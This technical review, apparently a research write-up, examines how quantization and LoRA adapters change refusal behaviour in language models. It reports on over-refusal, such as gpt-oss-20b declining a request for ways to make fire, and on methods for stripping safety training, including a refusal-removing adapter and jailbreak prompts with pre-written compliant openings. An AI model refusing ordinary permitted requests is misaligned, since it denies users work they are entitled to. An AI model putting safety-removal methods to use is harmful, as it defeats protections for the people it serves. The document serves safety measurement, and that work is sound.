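Abbas and colleagues tested eight models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on 520 harmful instructions, comparing 16-bit weights with 8-bit LLM.int8() and 4-bit NF4 quantization. Two people labelled 100 replies to check a typical phrase detector, which searched the first 200 characters for 30 stock phrases. The detector found only a third of the refusals to harmful requests. It missed one model family's refusals because they used curly apostrophes, and others because they came after a long preamble. The sample deliberately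 included extra replies of these kinds, but even without them the detector found only 60%. A corrected version found 80%.

With the corrected detector, the average refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 4.7 percentage points at 4 bits. After calibration against the human labels, the drop was 3.6 points, and harmful compliance rose by only 2.6. Detector error probably explains the difference between 4.7 and 3.6. The 1-point difference between 3.6 and 2.6 consists of replies that neither refused nor gave harmful help. The human labels are a weak standard too, since the two annotators often disagreed (Cohen's κ was 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

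The average also hides large differences between models. Non-refusal rose significantly at 4 bits in four of the eight models and fell significantly in none. In SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model from Hugging Face, it rose by 18.5 points at 4 bits but fell by 10.2 points at 8 bits.

The output of LLM.int8() also depends on which prompts share a batch. In each of six models, rearranging the batches changed between 57% and 119% as many 8-bit multiple-choice answers as moving from 16 bits to 8 had. Batch order also altered the 8-bit models' written replies. Abbas and colleagues traced the dependence to the rounding of activations to 8 bits, and NF4, which leaves activations at 16 bits, did not have it. An experiment that uses LLM.int8() as its mild control should therefore keep the batches fixed.

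### Why one changed answer proves little

A single prompt that the original model refuses and the 4-bit copy answers is weak evidence of quantization's effect, though people often use one to demonstrate it. Kaya's 8-bit controls show why. Running the same 16-bit weights twice gave identical text every time, so the software added no randomness. The 8-bit copies assigned almost exactly the same probabilities to reference text as the originals, yet only 8%, 35% and 7% of the three models' replies matched the 16-bit ones word for word. The judge's verdict on whether a reply was harmful changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts.

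A tiny change can alter one token and then the rest of the reply, as with the olympiad answers that switched in Tran and Yu's runs, so a request near the boundary between refusal and compliance can switch in either direction. With 562 prompts, a 10.1% change in verdicts is about 57 prompts, but the model's harmful rate fell by only 1.2 points, or about 7 prompts. So roughly 32 verdicts must have changed from harmful to safe and 25 from safe to harmful.

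A better test is McNemar's, which Kaya used, as did Abbas and colleagues. It uses only the prompts whose verdict changed and checks whether changes in either direction were equally likely. If they were, a split of 25 to 32 would be unremarkable, but a split of 54 to 13, which Kaya found for one of the 4-bit models, would almost never happen.

Random sampling makes single answers even less reliable. Kaya ran two of the 16-bit models twice with sampling turned on, and the runs disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for one model and 18.9% for the other. A 16-bit run and a 4-bit run disagreed only slightly more often, on 18.1% and 19.4%. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) scored how consistently models treated each of 876 prompts across random seeds and temperatures, and 14.3% fell below the paper's stability threshold. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of changed verdicts rose from 5.1% at temperature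 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

### Three small models compared prompt by prompt

Kaya's study has the most careful controls of the audits here. It covers Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, converted to 4 bits with mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers. Each quantized model answered the same prompts as its 16-bit original. Kaya chose the main tests before collecting the data for them, but recorded them privately rather than in a public registry.

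Every model was tested in two ways. In the first test, the model received 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already written, and continued from there. This measures how easily a model stops refusing once its reply has begun to comply. In the second, the model received 400 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests written to get around refusals) and wrote the whole reply itself. A separate set of 200 prompts was used for exploration beforehand.

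The table gives the change in harmful compliance relative to the 16-bit model, in percentage points.

| Model | Opening supplied, 8-bit | Opening supplied, 4-bit | Jailbreak prompts, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.7 | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.2 | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.2 | −1.6 | +3.8 |

Only two changes were clearly different from zero. Qwen2.5-3B continued 18.0% of the harmful replies before quantization and 24.2% after (+6.2 points). Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits (−10.3 points), while its 8-bit copy showed no significant change. Qwen3-4B's rise of 3.8 points was not significant after correction for the number of tests, although the exploratory prompts had suggested a rise of 10 points.

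Kaya also labelled 800 replies from the supplied-opening test by hand, without seeing which build had produced them. By these labels, the Qwen2.5-3B increase was 19.4 points (uncertainty range 6.0 to 33.4). The judge's figure is lower mainly because replies stopped at 128 tokens. The judge tended to count a reply only if the harmful content appeared in it, whereas Kaya counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. Both methods found an increase, but its size remains uncertain, and Kaya was the only human annotator. The Llama result has no human labels, but a second judge model also found a drop, of 7.2 points.

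The 4-bit Llama model refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests that Kaya had taken from a set written in jailbreak style, but it refused ordinary safe questions as often as before. It had not become better at recognizing harm. When the software began each reply to the same jailbreak-style prompts with "Sure, here is", the difference between the 4-bit and 16-bit models disappeared. Rounding seems to have changed how this model begins its reply to a suspicious-looking prompt.

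General damage does not explain the results either. Kaya measured how much probability each build gave to the original model's own harmless replies. MXFP4 did worst on this measure for every model, yet it did not make Qwen2.5-3B continue more harmful replies. The 4-bit Llama lost less probability than the other two 4-bit models but had the largest change in refusal.

### Size of the error or its pattern

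Quantization could change refusal because of how much the weights move or because of where each weight moves. To separate these explanations, Kaya built models with artificial errors as large as the real quantization error, E = Q(W) − W. There were four kinds of build, all stored at 16 bits.

- W − E reverses the error, so every weight that rounding pushed up goes down by the same amount.
- Three shuffled builds keep the error values in each group of 64 weights but assign them to different weights in the group.
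- Three builds replace E with random bell-curve noise of the same size in each row.
- W + ½E and W + 2E move the weights in the real direction by half or twice as much.

If any error of this size shifted a model in the same direction, the shuffled and random builds would have the same effect as the real rounding error. If the error's particular pattern matters, the shifts from those builds should scatter around zero, and reversing the error should reverse the shift. Kaya tested each model in the setting where rounding had changed its behavior. The table gives the changes in harmful compliance, in points.

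| Weights | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| W + E, stored at 16 bits | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Average of six shuffled or random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| W − E | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| W + ½E | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| W + 2E | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six artificial errors had an average effect close to zero, while the real error's effect grew with its size and changed sign when Kaya reversed the error. This is good evidence that a 4-bit build shifts refusal because of the specific way it rounds that model's weights. Two builds of one model with the same number of bits can therefore behave differently.

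The evidence for Llama is less clear than the averages suggest. Individual artificial errors changed its compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, and all three shuffled errors lowered it, by an average of 4.8 points, almost half of the real effect. Kaya estimates that up to a third of Llama's shift does not depend on the sign of the error, so the model may refuse more under several kinds of disturbance. Neither reversed build on its own differed significantly from the original, but each differed clearly from the real 4-bit build.

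The half-size error also shows that a routine quality check can miss a change in refusal. It left Llama's probabilities on harmless text almost unchanged, with a difference of 0.005 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability), but it already reduced compliance with jailbreak prompts by 5.8 points.

An adapter loaded separately runs on the quantized weights, W + E, so it starts from any shift in refusal that the rounding error E has caused. Merging the adapter before quantization leaves most weights with the same rounding error, as calculated earlier, so a similar shift should appear in the merged model. However, Kaya did not test any adapters.

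### Why Q4_K_M may differ from other 4-bit builds

In the setting where the default 4-bit build shifted both models, Q4_K_M shifted neither by more than chance could explain (−1.2 points for Qwen2.5-3B and +2.5 for Llama-3.2-3B). A higher bit count does not explain the Qwen2.5-3B result, because an mlx-lm build with the same average as its Q4_K_M file, 5.00 bits per weight, raised harmful continuations by 4.1 points. AWQ reproduced the Qwen shift (+4.8) but not the Llama one (+1.0), and GPTQ lowered Llama's compliance by 5.2 points. Kaya excluded the GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B because it was broken.

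This result and Kadadekar's 2.7-point maximum over six models make Q4_K_M look fairly safe from unplanned changes in refusal. But one of Kadadekar's six Q4_K_M builds failed a wider safety check, and Kaya's version changed the verdict on 15.8% and 11.5% of individual prompts. Kaya made the files without an importance matrix (statistics from sample text that guide the rounding), so the result may not apply to files that use one.

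Differences between builds also explain much of the disagreement between audits. Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate fell 22.7 points under AWQ in Kadadekar's tests but hardly changed in Kaya's AWQ build of the same model. The two studies used different prompts, scoring and software, and AWQ's rounding depends on sample text, so even two files labeled AWQ can contain different errors. Sampling temperature also matters. Abbas and colleagues cite work by Prasad and Pal (2026) in which temperature affected safety more than standard 4-bit quantization did.

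### The refusal direction

Earlier research on full-precision models found that refusal depends largely on one direction in the activations. Researchers find it by subtracting a layer's average activation over harmless requests from its average over harmful ones. Suppressing the component along this direction makes a model stop refusing, and adding the direction makes it refuse harmless requests.

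Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the refusal direction in compressed versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After 8-bit LLM.int8() and AWQ quantization, the most effective direction came from the same layer and token position as in the original model. Kaya puts the cosine similarity between the old and new directions in that study above 0.99. Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, moved the source of the direction in four of the five cases tested. Suppressing the direction still removed refusals from the compressed models, and adding it still caused them.

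This matters for adapters because the refusal direction that an adapter was trained to act on at 16 bits should be nearly the same in a quantized copy. The quantized model may still refuse less often, though. Chhabra and Khalili linked a shift in the direction to a loss of safety, but they checked this only on pruned models whose direction had moved. In Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds, the cosine similarity with the original direction stayed above 0.97 even when refusal had collapsed, and it did not distinguish the dangerous builds from the others.

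The refusal direction can stay the same while prompts push a model's activations less far along it. Kaya measured that distance just before each model began to generate and compared it with the 16-bit model's. With a supplied opening, the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B had activations 0.80 units further from refusal, which fits its rise in harmful continuations. On jailbreak prompts they were 1.42 units further away, but the build's compliance did not change significantly. In the supplied-opening test, MXFP4 and one of the random errors moved the activations 0.61 and 0.66 units away from refusal without making the model more compliant. Over 15 builds, the correlation between this movement and behaviour was too weak to rule out chance.

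For Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation over 14 builds was just significant, and the 4-bit model moved slightly towards refusal, by 0.13 units. But the build with the doubled error moved 0.33 units away from refusal, even though its compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 17.8 points. Movement along the direction therefore does not predict whether a build will refuse more or less.

Prosvirnin and colleagues used a different internal measure. They counted the words related to danger or refusal among those a model is closest to saying just before its reply begins. The score is the probability that a random harmful prompt produces more such words than a random harmless one. It hardly changed at 8 bits. At 4 bits, Qwen3-1.7B had the largest drop among the models, from 0.895 to about 0.854, but its share of harmful replies also fell slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%.

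## Refusal-changing fine-tuning measured on quantized models

Researchers have removed nearly all of a large model's refusals with an adapter trained on its 8-bit weights, but no published study appears to test one refusal-removing adapter at several precisions. The clearest measurement of how much rounding can undo a change in refusal comes from a harmless Nvidia experiment, in which a fine-tuned model lost more than half of its improvement when it was converted back to 4 bits.

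### An adapter trained on an 8-bit model

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, trained a refusal-removing adapter on an 8-bit copy of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B. They tested the adapted model on RefusalBench, their own set of 783 harmful questions in seven categories, and on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions.

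| Test | Original model | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| RefusalBench, requests refused | 744 of 783 (95%) | 5 of 783 (0.6%) |
| AdvBench, requests refused | almost all | 5 of 520 (1%) |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62% | 63% |
| HellaSwag (commonsense sentence completion) | 82% | 83% |

The adapter had less effect on a separate group of 103 copyright questions. With these included, the refusal rate was 1.9%, which implies that the model still declined about 12 of them. Lermen and colleagues also largely eliminated refusals in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions and in Mistral's open model Mixtral.

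The refusal counts for the 70B model are fairly trustworthy. A program searched for stock refusal phrases, and for RefusalBench a person also read all 886 replies and added the refusals that the program had missed. But Lermen and colleagues did not report how many replies contained real harmful content, so some of the 778 non-refusals may have been vague or wrong. It is unlikely that many were gibberish, because the model's scores on general ability did not change.

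The main text gives the training precision (8 bits) but not the test precision. Testing on the 8-bit copy would have been easier, since a model of this size takes up about 140 GB at 16 bits, twice as much as at 8 bits. If the tests used the 8-bit copy, the adapter ran on the same weights it was trained on, and the result doesn't show whether it would transfer to others. If they used 16-bit weights, the adapter kept its effect on weights it wasn't trained on. Neither case involves 4-bit weights, which have much larger rounding errors.

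### Newer models

Later studies also find that fine-tuning removes refusals, though few separate this effect from that of rounding. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to protect refusals during fine-tuning, used ordinary LoRA as its baseline. After LoRA fine-tuning on harmful examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complied with 72% to 79% of harmful requests, depending on the test set. On AdvBench, it complied with 74% and refused 26%. These figures add up to 100%, which suggests that the scoring counted every non-refusal as harmful compliance, including any muddled replies. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost its refusals similarly. Even fine-tuning on school mathematics problems sharply reduced refusals, so an adapter can change refusal behavior without being trained to do so.

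Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, address the question more directly because they quantized their fine-tuned models. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat on data that included some harmful examples, then measured a "harmful score" on part of AdvBench, where lower is safer. At full precision, four of these models scored between 40.4% and 51.0%, compared with 3.1% for a model fine-tuned on clean data. After 8-bit rounding with the Q-realign method, the four scored between 7.9% and 11.0%, and their average accuracy on MMLU hardly changed.

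Q-realign tunes the quantizer to push the model back toward refusing, so its results don't show that 8-bit rounding alone restored the refusals. The method adjusts settings such as where the quantizer clips large weights. On harmless inputs, it tries to make the quantized layers produce the same activations as the unrounded ones. On harmful inputs, it tries to move their activations away from a boundary that separated harmful from harmless requests in the original, safe model. The main comparison doesn't include the same fine-tuned models rounded to 8 bits without the adjustment for harmful inputs. Ordinary 8-bit rounding would probably have kept most of the adapter's effect, because its steps are small and the adapter was merged before rounding.

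Tan and colleagues show that whoever quantizes a model can build a safety correction into the conversion, without further fine-tuning. This could help a company that fine-tunes a model for a service and wants to keep the model's refusals. It offers little protection against someone who wants to remove the refusals, because that person can use an ordinary quantizer.

In one of their experiments, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models before quantization and then measured harmful compliance on the quantized copies, which is the right order for studying a merged change. They conclude that fine-tuning can degrade safety no matter how well aligned the original model is. However, finding how much of the change rounding removed also requires a score for the same fine-tuned model before quantization.

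Two other studies train models to refuse more instead of less, which lets researchers study a change in refusal without producing a harmful adapter. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained such adapters on 4-bit NF4 weights, then merged them into the 16-bit base before testing on 296 harmful requests. The merged model lacked the rounding error present in training, so any correction the adapters had learned for it was no longer needed. Testing the same adapters on the NF4 base could have shown whether this affects refusal.

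*MixAT* (2025) trained models with and without 4-bit quantization to resist attacks that try to get around refusals. It tested the models trained without quantization both at their original precision and at 4 bits. These models seemed less robust than those trained in 4-bit form, as measured by the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded. Because the two groups were trained differently, the gap does not cleanly measure the effect of rounding a finished model.

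The next table compares the precisions in these studies. The last column gives the weights each fine-tuned model ran on during scoring.

| Study | Change to refusal | Weights used in training | Weights used in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | removes it | 8-bit | not given in the main text |
| Tan and colleagues | weakens it | not quantized | full precision; 8-bit only with a safety correction |
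| *Before Retrieval Begins* | strengthens it | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| *MixAT* | strengthens it | 4-bit or not quantized | 4-bit and original precision |

### Losing a refusal change in gpt-oss-20b

The best evidence that rounding can undo a change in refusal comes from gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with most of its weights in the 4-bit MXFP4 format. Nvidia's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (August 2025) described two fine-tuning experiments, one to make the model reason in languages other than English and one to reduce over-refusal using FalseReject, a set of harmless prompts from Amazon. The original model could refuse even a request for five ways to make fire.

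Nvidia's engineers expanded the weights to 16 bits, fine-tuned the model and measured the share of validation prompts it passed. They then rounded the fine-tuned model back to MXFP4 and measured again. In another version, they continued training with the rounding simulated (quantization-aware training) before converting the model to MXFP4.

| Version of gpt-oss-20b | Harmless requests, pass rate | Reasoning in other languages, pass rate |
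|---|---|---|
| Original, MXFP4 | 30% | 16% |
| Fine-tuned, 16-bit | 98% | 99% |
| Fine-tuned, rounded back to MXFP4 | 59% | 89% |
| Fine-tuned, then trained through the rounding, MXFP4 | 97% | 100% |

Fine-tuning raised the pass rate on harmless requests by 68 points, but rounding the weights to MXFP4, a 4-bit format, removed 39 of those points (57%). On the language task, rounding removed 10 of the 83 points gained (12%). The final version is also in MXFP4 and performs as well as the 16-bit model, so the format can store the new behaviour, and the loss came from how the weights were converted.

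The base model was already in MXFP4, so Nvidia merged its change into weights that lay on the 4-bit grid. Theory predicts that rounding can erase small changes in this case. The 39 points are not an ordinary side effect of quantizing the base, because the original model's 30% was measured after that rounding.

Nvidia doesn't say in either of its two posts about the experiment whether it used LoRA. The longer post, *Fine-Tuning gpt-oss for Accuracy and Performance with Quantization Aware Training*, describes training on the expanded 16-bit weights, and the shorter one lists QLoRA as a different technique. This wording fits full fine-tuning better, but it could also describe a merged adapter. Nvidia's documentation page *GPT-OSS Models* doesn't settle the question, since it includes tested settings for both LoRA and full fine-tuning of this model.

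Rounding affects both in the same way because it applies to the summed weights. In a notebook on adapting gpt-oss to Korean news writing, OpenAI similarly recommends training an adapter in 16-bit or with QLoRA, merging it, and then rounding the merged model to MXFP4. Nvidia's model lost most of its new willingness to answer at that rounding step.

The exact numbers are not very reliable. They come from a vendor's small demonstration of its own software, and the posts give neither the number of validation prompts nor a definition of a pass. The longer post gives a final score of 98% on both tasks, while the shorter one gives 97% and 100%, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful. The 39-point loss is much harder to explain by chance, because even with only 50 prompts, a pass rate of 59% would have a standard error of about 7 points.

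The definition of a pass could matter more. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) used 4-bit QLoRA to train models that refuse fewer harmless requests. Its automatic judge correctly sorted refusals from compliance on 98% of 120 examples, but harmless requests still needed a second, stricter judge because some replies only looked like compliance. The rounded model may have been less helpful than 59% suggests if Nvidia's scoring was lenient. If it was strict, some of the 41% of failures may have been poor answers instead of refusals.

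### Why one change survived better than the other

The same format and conversion removed most of the gain from reducing over-refusal but little of the gain from changing the language of the model's reasoning, and Nvidia doesn't explain why. The most obvious possible explanation is that reducing over-refusal needed a smaller change to the weights, since rounding erases more of a small change than of a large one. Nvidia gives no weight measurements that could confirm this.

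Refusal may also depend on a threshold. Fine-tuning may have to shift the model by a certain amount before it answers a suspicious-looking request, so losing part of that shift could bring back many refusals at once. A model that has learned to reason in French might lose the same fraction of its change and still reason in French. The location of the changes could also matter. Nvidia's code for this model rounds only the feed-forward weights, so any change to the attention matrices stays at 16 bits. If the language task relied more on attention, more of its change would have survived. One experiment with two tasks can't distinguish between these explanations.

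The over-refusal result is also worse than the results of Kaya or the other audits would suggest for rounding alone, and worse than Li, Wang and colleagues found on ordinary tasks. Their merged adapters kept at least 86% of their gains on gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek after nearest-value rounding, but at most 9% when a more careful search chose the scales. Of Nvidia's two results, 43% lies between these extremes and 88% is near the better one. The posts don't specify how the scales were set.

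Merging a refusal-removing adapter into an MXFP4 base probably weakens it through rounding too, since both this kind of training and training against over-refusal push a model toward answering requests it would otherwise decline. But training against over-refusal tries to preserve refusals of harmful requests, which may require a subtler change than removing refusals altogether, and a larger, coarser change would survive rounding better. The result also doesn't cover loading an adapter separately or merging it before quantization, where theory predicts much smaller losses.

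### Adapter effects beside the effect of quantization alone

Quantization alone usually changes refusal much less than fine-tuning aimed at refusal does, as the following table shows. All changes are in percentage points.

| Cause of the change | What the researchers measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter on Llama 2-Chat 70B (Lermen and colleagues) | refusal of harmful requests | −94 |
| Fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b (Nvidia) | pass rate on harmless requests | +68 |
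| Rounding that fine-tuned model to MXFP4 (Nvidia) | pass rate on harmless requests | −39 |
| Default 4-bit rounding, three models (Kaya) | harmful compliance | −10.3 to +6.2 |
| 4-bit NF4 rounding, eight small models (Abbas and colleagues) | over-refusal | −15.2 to +22.4 |
| Q4_K_M rounding, six models (Kadadekar) | refusal rate | at most 2.7 either way |
| AWQ or GPTQ rounding (Kadadekar) | refusal rate | up to 56.8 |

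The over-refusal figures come from 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous. Abbas and colleagues found almost no average change, with 18.6% refused at 16 bits, 19.6% at 8 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. But at 4 bits, the average combines large shifts in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-0.5B's refusal rate rose 22.4 percentage points, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's fell 15.2 points. At 8 bits, no model changed by more than 3.6 points, and none of the changes was significant. Someone testing an adapter like Nvidia's at 4 bits could therefore mistake a shift in the base model for a gain or loss from the adapter, at least with very small models.

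The largest shift Kadadekar reports is close in size to the effect of some adapters, so an adapter could look weak on such a quantized copy just because rounding had already removed much of the refusal.

The size of a shift in percentage points also depends on the starting rate. Compliance with jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0% to 34.8% in Kaya's 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B. The odds of not complying (the share that did not comply divided by the share that did) rose from 1.22 to 1.87, a factor of about 1.5. Suppose that 4-bit rounding raised an adapted model's odds of refusing by the same factor.

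- A model that refused 5 of 783 requests would refuse about 8, so the refusal rate would rise from 0.6% to 1.0%.
- A model that refused 26%, like the fine-tuned Qwen model in *RefusalGuard*, would refuse about 35%.

This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that rounding shifts the odds of different models by a constant factor. It suggests that a strong adapter would keep nearly all of its effect despite a shift in the base model, while the results of an adapter with a partial effect would be noticeably less predictable. In Nvidia's experiment, rounding multiplied the odds of failure by about 34, from 2 failures per 98 passes to 41 per 59. That is far more than a typical shift in the base model could produce, and it is consistent with the model having lost part of its training.

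### The missing comparison

No published paper appears to have directly compared one refusal-removing adapter's scores on full-precision, 8-bit, 4-bit and GGUF copies of the same model, though hobbyists may have done so informally. Lermen and colleagues did not release their adapter's weights, to prevent misuse, so other researchers can't use it for this comparison.

A useful experiment would train one adapter at 16 bits and load it, unmerged, with 16-bit, 8-bit, 4-bit NF4 and Q4_K_M copies of its base model. Running each copy with and without the adapter would take eight runs. Merging the adapter into each of the three quantized formats, once before quantization and once after, would add six more. These fourteen runs would separate the effect of rounding the base's weights from the effect of merging.

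If r is a copy's refusal rate without the adapter and a is its rate with it, the share of the adapter's effect that survives at 4 bits is

(r₄ − a₄) / (r₁₆ − a₁₆)

The ratio can mislead if reported alone. It falls when rounding has already lowered r₄, even if the adapted copy refuses no more often than before. It also can't show how close an adapter is to failing, because an adapter with strength to spare and one that barely works can both reduce refusal to 1%. Testing at reduced adapter strength would distinguish them. The study would need to report all four rates, harmful compliance, and results from a test of general ability, so that garbled replies aren't counted as successful removal of refusal.

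Small test sets would make the result hard to interpret. Suppose refusals rose from 1 in 100 requests at 16 bits to 5 in 100 at 4 bits, because four requests changed from answered to refused and none changed back. An exact test would give a 12.5% probability of a split at least that uneven by chance. With 783 requests, the same rates would mean about 8 and 39 refusals, a difference that chance would almost never produce. *MixAT* gives an example of how unstable small samples can be. One automated attack succeeded against the same model on 42.5% of 40 requests but on only 20.8% of 240.

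Researchers could run most of these experiments without creating an adapter that removes refusals. Adapters that reduce over-refusal or add refusals change the same decision and are safe to publish. Repeating Nvidia's experiment with a documented LoRA adapter, on a model that has a public 16-bit original, would show whether the 39-point loss comes from refusal itself or from merging into weights that were already rounded.

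## How adapters are loaded, shared and checked in practice

Tools that apply a full-precision adapter to a quantized model today usually keep the two separate, which in theory causes the smallest loss. PEFT, llama.cpp and vLLM all run the adapter beside the rounded weights. Several tools can also merge the adapter into the weights, and anyone who downloads a merged file gets the result of whichever merge method the uploader chose.

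### What each program does

PEFT is Hugging Face's library for training and running adapters. Hugging Face also operates a large public hub for sharing open models. Ollama and llama.cpp are mainly for running models on personal computers.

| Program | Adapter on a quantized base | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| PEFT | runs separately | optional, for some formats only |
| llama.cpp | runs separately since July 2024 | a companion tool writes a merged file |
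| Ollama | not specified in its documentation | accepts models merged beforehand |
| vLLM | runs separately | not part of loading an adapter |

According to its public source code, vLLM multiplies the input x of each adapted layer by the base weights in their quantized format. It then passes the same x through the adapter matrices A and B and adds the result to the base output. An optional mode does both calculations at the same time and adds the results at the end. Neither mode changes the stored weights.

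Answers on forums are less reliable. In *How LoRA (bf16) is fused into a GPTQ 8bit model?*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a long reply that reads like automated output describes vLLM as expanding the 8-bit weights and fusing the adapter with them in one routine. Another participant corrected this by pointing to the code, which adds the adapter's output to the quantized layer's output. The difference matters because adding the adapter to expanded 16-bit weights could round away very small changes, as happened to the weak Nemotron adapter that Sandha and colleagues merged at 16 bits. Adding the outputs avoids rounding the summed weights, though it can still lose an extremely small contribution.

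vLLM's example code for quantized models loads adapters on three kinds of base. One is a bitsandbytes base with an adapter from the QLoRA project. The others are an AWQ and a GPTQ copy of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and both use the same adapter file. The example only prints replies to a few short prompts, so it shows that the combinations run and not that the adapter keeps its full effect. It also attaches adapters request by request on all three bases. An apparently automated reply in another forum thread, *Support for Deploying 4-bit Fine-Tuned Model with LoRA on vLLM*, ruled this out for bitsandbytes, so that reply is probably out of date.

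PEFT freezes the base weights and adds the adapter as extra parameters. Hugging Face's *Quantization*, a guide for PEFT users, covers base models quantized with bitsandbytes, GPTQ and several less common formats. It focuses on training, but an adapter trained elsewhere can run on a quantized base model in the same way. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes adapters as convenient to share, store and load. Users can add, switch or delete them without altering the base model.

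Ollama's *Importing a Model* describes how to build a new model from a base model and an adapter, but doesn't specify whether Ollama merges the two at that point or keeps them separate. Ollama's *Modelfile Reference*, which covers the recipe file for building models, lists eight instructions but omits the one that the import guide uses to attach an adapter. The company may have dropped the feature, or the list may be incomplete. Anyone who needs to know how Ollama treats an adapter can test the installed version.

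### llama.cpp before and after July 2024

llama.cpp has used each of the three ways of combining an adapter with a quantized model. Until July 2024, it changed the weights of the loaded model in memory. If the user supplied only a 4-bit file, the program added the adapter to the rounded weights and stored the sum in the same 4-bit format. This is merging into a quantized base.

The user could also supply a second, higher-precision copy of the model. For the layers that the adapter modified, llama.cpp then added the adapter to the weights from that copy and quantized the result. This merged the adapter before quantization, on the user's machine, each time the model loaded.

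The developers replaced both procedures in a change titled *Refactor lora adapter support*. Since then, the program has loaded the adapter as a separate object and added its output while the model runs. The table shows the earlier worked example, with a uniform change of 0.001 and a 4-bit step of 0.05, under each procedure. Real GGUF types place their levels differently, so the figures are only illustrative.

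| llama.cpp procedure | Weights the layer uses | Average change kept |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2024, 4-bit file only | Q(Q(W) + BA) | 0 |
| Before July 2024, with a higher-precision copy | Q(W + BA) | 0.001, with noise |
| Since July 2024 | Q(W) + BA | 0.001 |

The same 4-bit file and adapter could therefore behave differently before and after an update. Reports from before July 2024 that an adapter had no effect on a 4-bit GGUF model may well have been accurate, but they are poor evidence of how the program behaves now.

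The old procedure was worse with several adapters, because llama.cpp used the higher-precision copy only for the first one. It merged every later adapter into the weights in memory, which it had already quantized. Changing adapters also required reloading the model, because llama.cpp would otherwise have added the new adapter on top of the old one.

By August 2025, *llama-cli* had options for loading adapters and setting their strength but none for supplying a higher-precision base, according to Debian's manual page. It no longer needs such a base because the adapter's change is never converted to the 4-bit format. The layer uses Q(W) + sBA, where s is the strength, so s = 0 gives the quantized model without the adapter. A tester can therefore compare the same file with and without the adapter, which a merged file does not allow.

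An adapter loaded separately from the base model may still be rounded. llama.cpp's converter writes adapters at 16 bits by default but can also write them at 32 or 8 bits. An 8-bit adapter has rounded B and A matrices, which introduce error separately from the rounding of W. Tran and Yu found that rounding adapters was less safe than rounding the base, but they used a different program and different formats.

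llama.cpp's *export-lora* tool merges one or more adapters into a base model and saves the result as a single file. Its default output name is for a 16-bit file. The tool's history includes a fix for quantized base models on 25 July 2024, so it evidently accepts quantized as well as full-precision weights.

If a user quantizes the merged file, the result depends on which weights the tool started from. Starting from the original 16-bit weights amounts to merging before quantization, while starting from a 4-bit file amounts to merging into a quantized base, which can erase the adapter. Two uploaders could therefore use the same tool, adapter and final format and publish files that behave differently.

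### What the documentation warns about merging

Hugging Face's advice on merging in PEFT depends on the quantized format.

- With AQLM, merging is not possible. AQLM represents each group of 8 to 16 weights as a sum of entries from shared lists, so there are no individual rounded weights to which PEFT could add a change. Users have to save the adapter separately.
- With Intel Neural Compressor, which can convert models to FP8 for Intel's accelerator chips, PEFT supports loading adapters but not merging them.
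- With torchao, a quantization library for PyTorch, merging works correctly only for LoRA adapters on one 8-bit integer type.

The torchao warning is the most serious. Hugging Face writes in its guide that other combinations will probably cause an error and that, if they don't, the results will still be incorrect. This is probably because torchao leaves a layer's class unchanged and replaces only the type of the weights inside it, so code written for ordinary layers may accept a quantized layer and handle its weights wrongly.

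PEFT can merge adapters into 4-bit bitsandbytes layers, but it displays a warning that rounding errors may change the generated text. The warning is accurate but mild, since Li, Wang and colleagues found that merging removed most of an adapter's benefit in some 4-bit models. A user could easily take "may get different generations" to mean only slightly different wording.

These warnings help with adapters that change refusal, because a failed merge can look like a safe model. Suppose a tester merges a refusal-removing adapter into a 4-bit copy, finds that the model still refuses nearly every request and concludes that quantization protects it. If the second rounding erased the adapter, that result applies only to the merged file, and another user who loads the same adapter separately may get a model that answers those requests. The tester can detect the problem by running the adapter separately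 on the same base and comparing the replies.

### Advice about adapters trained on quantized bases

Ollama tells users to run an adapter on the base model it was trained on, because a different base will give erratic results. It also recommends adapters trained without quantization over QLoRA adapters, because most training frameworks quantize models in different ways.

The second recommendation agrees with the theory, because a QLoRA adapter's correction C is specific to the quantized base it was trained on.

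Ollama gives no measurements, however, and the available experiments do not show how large the penalty is for an ordinary QLoRA adapter moved to a GGUF base. Tran and Yu found little loss when they moved adapters between 8-bit and 16-bit bases, but 4-bit quantization introduces much larger errors.

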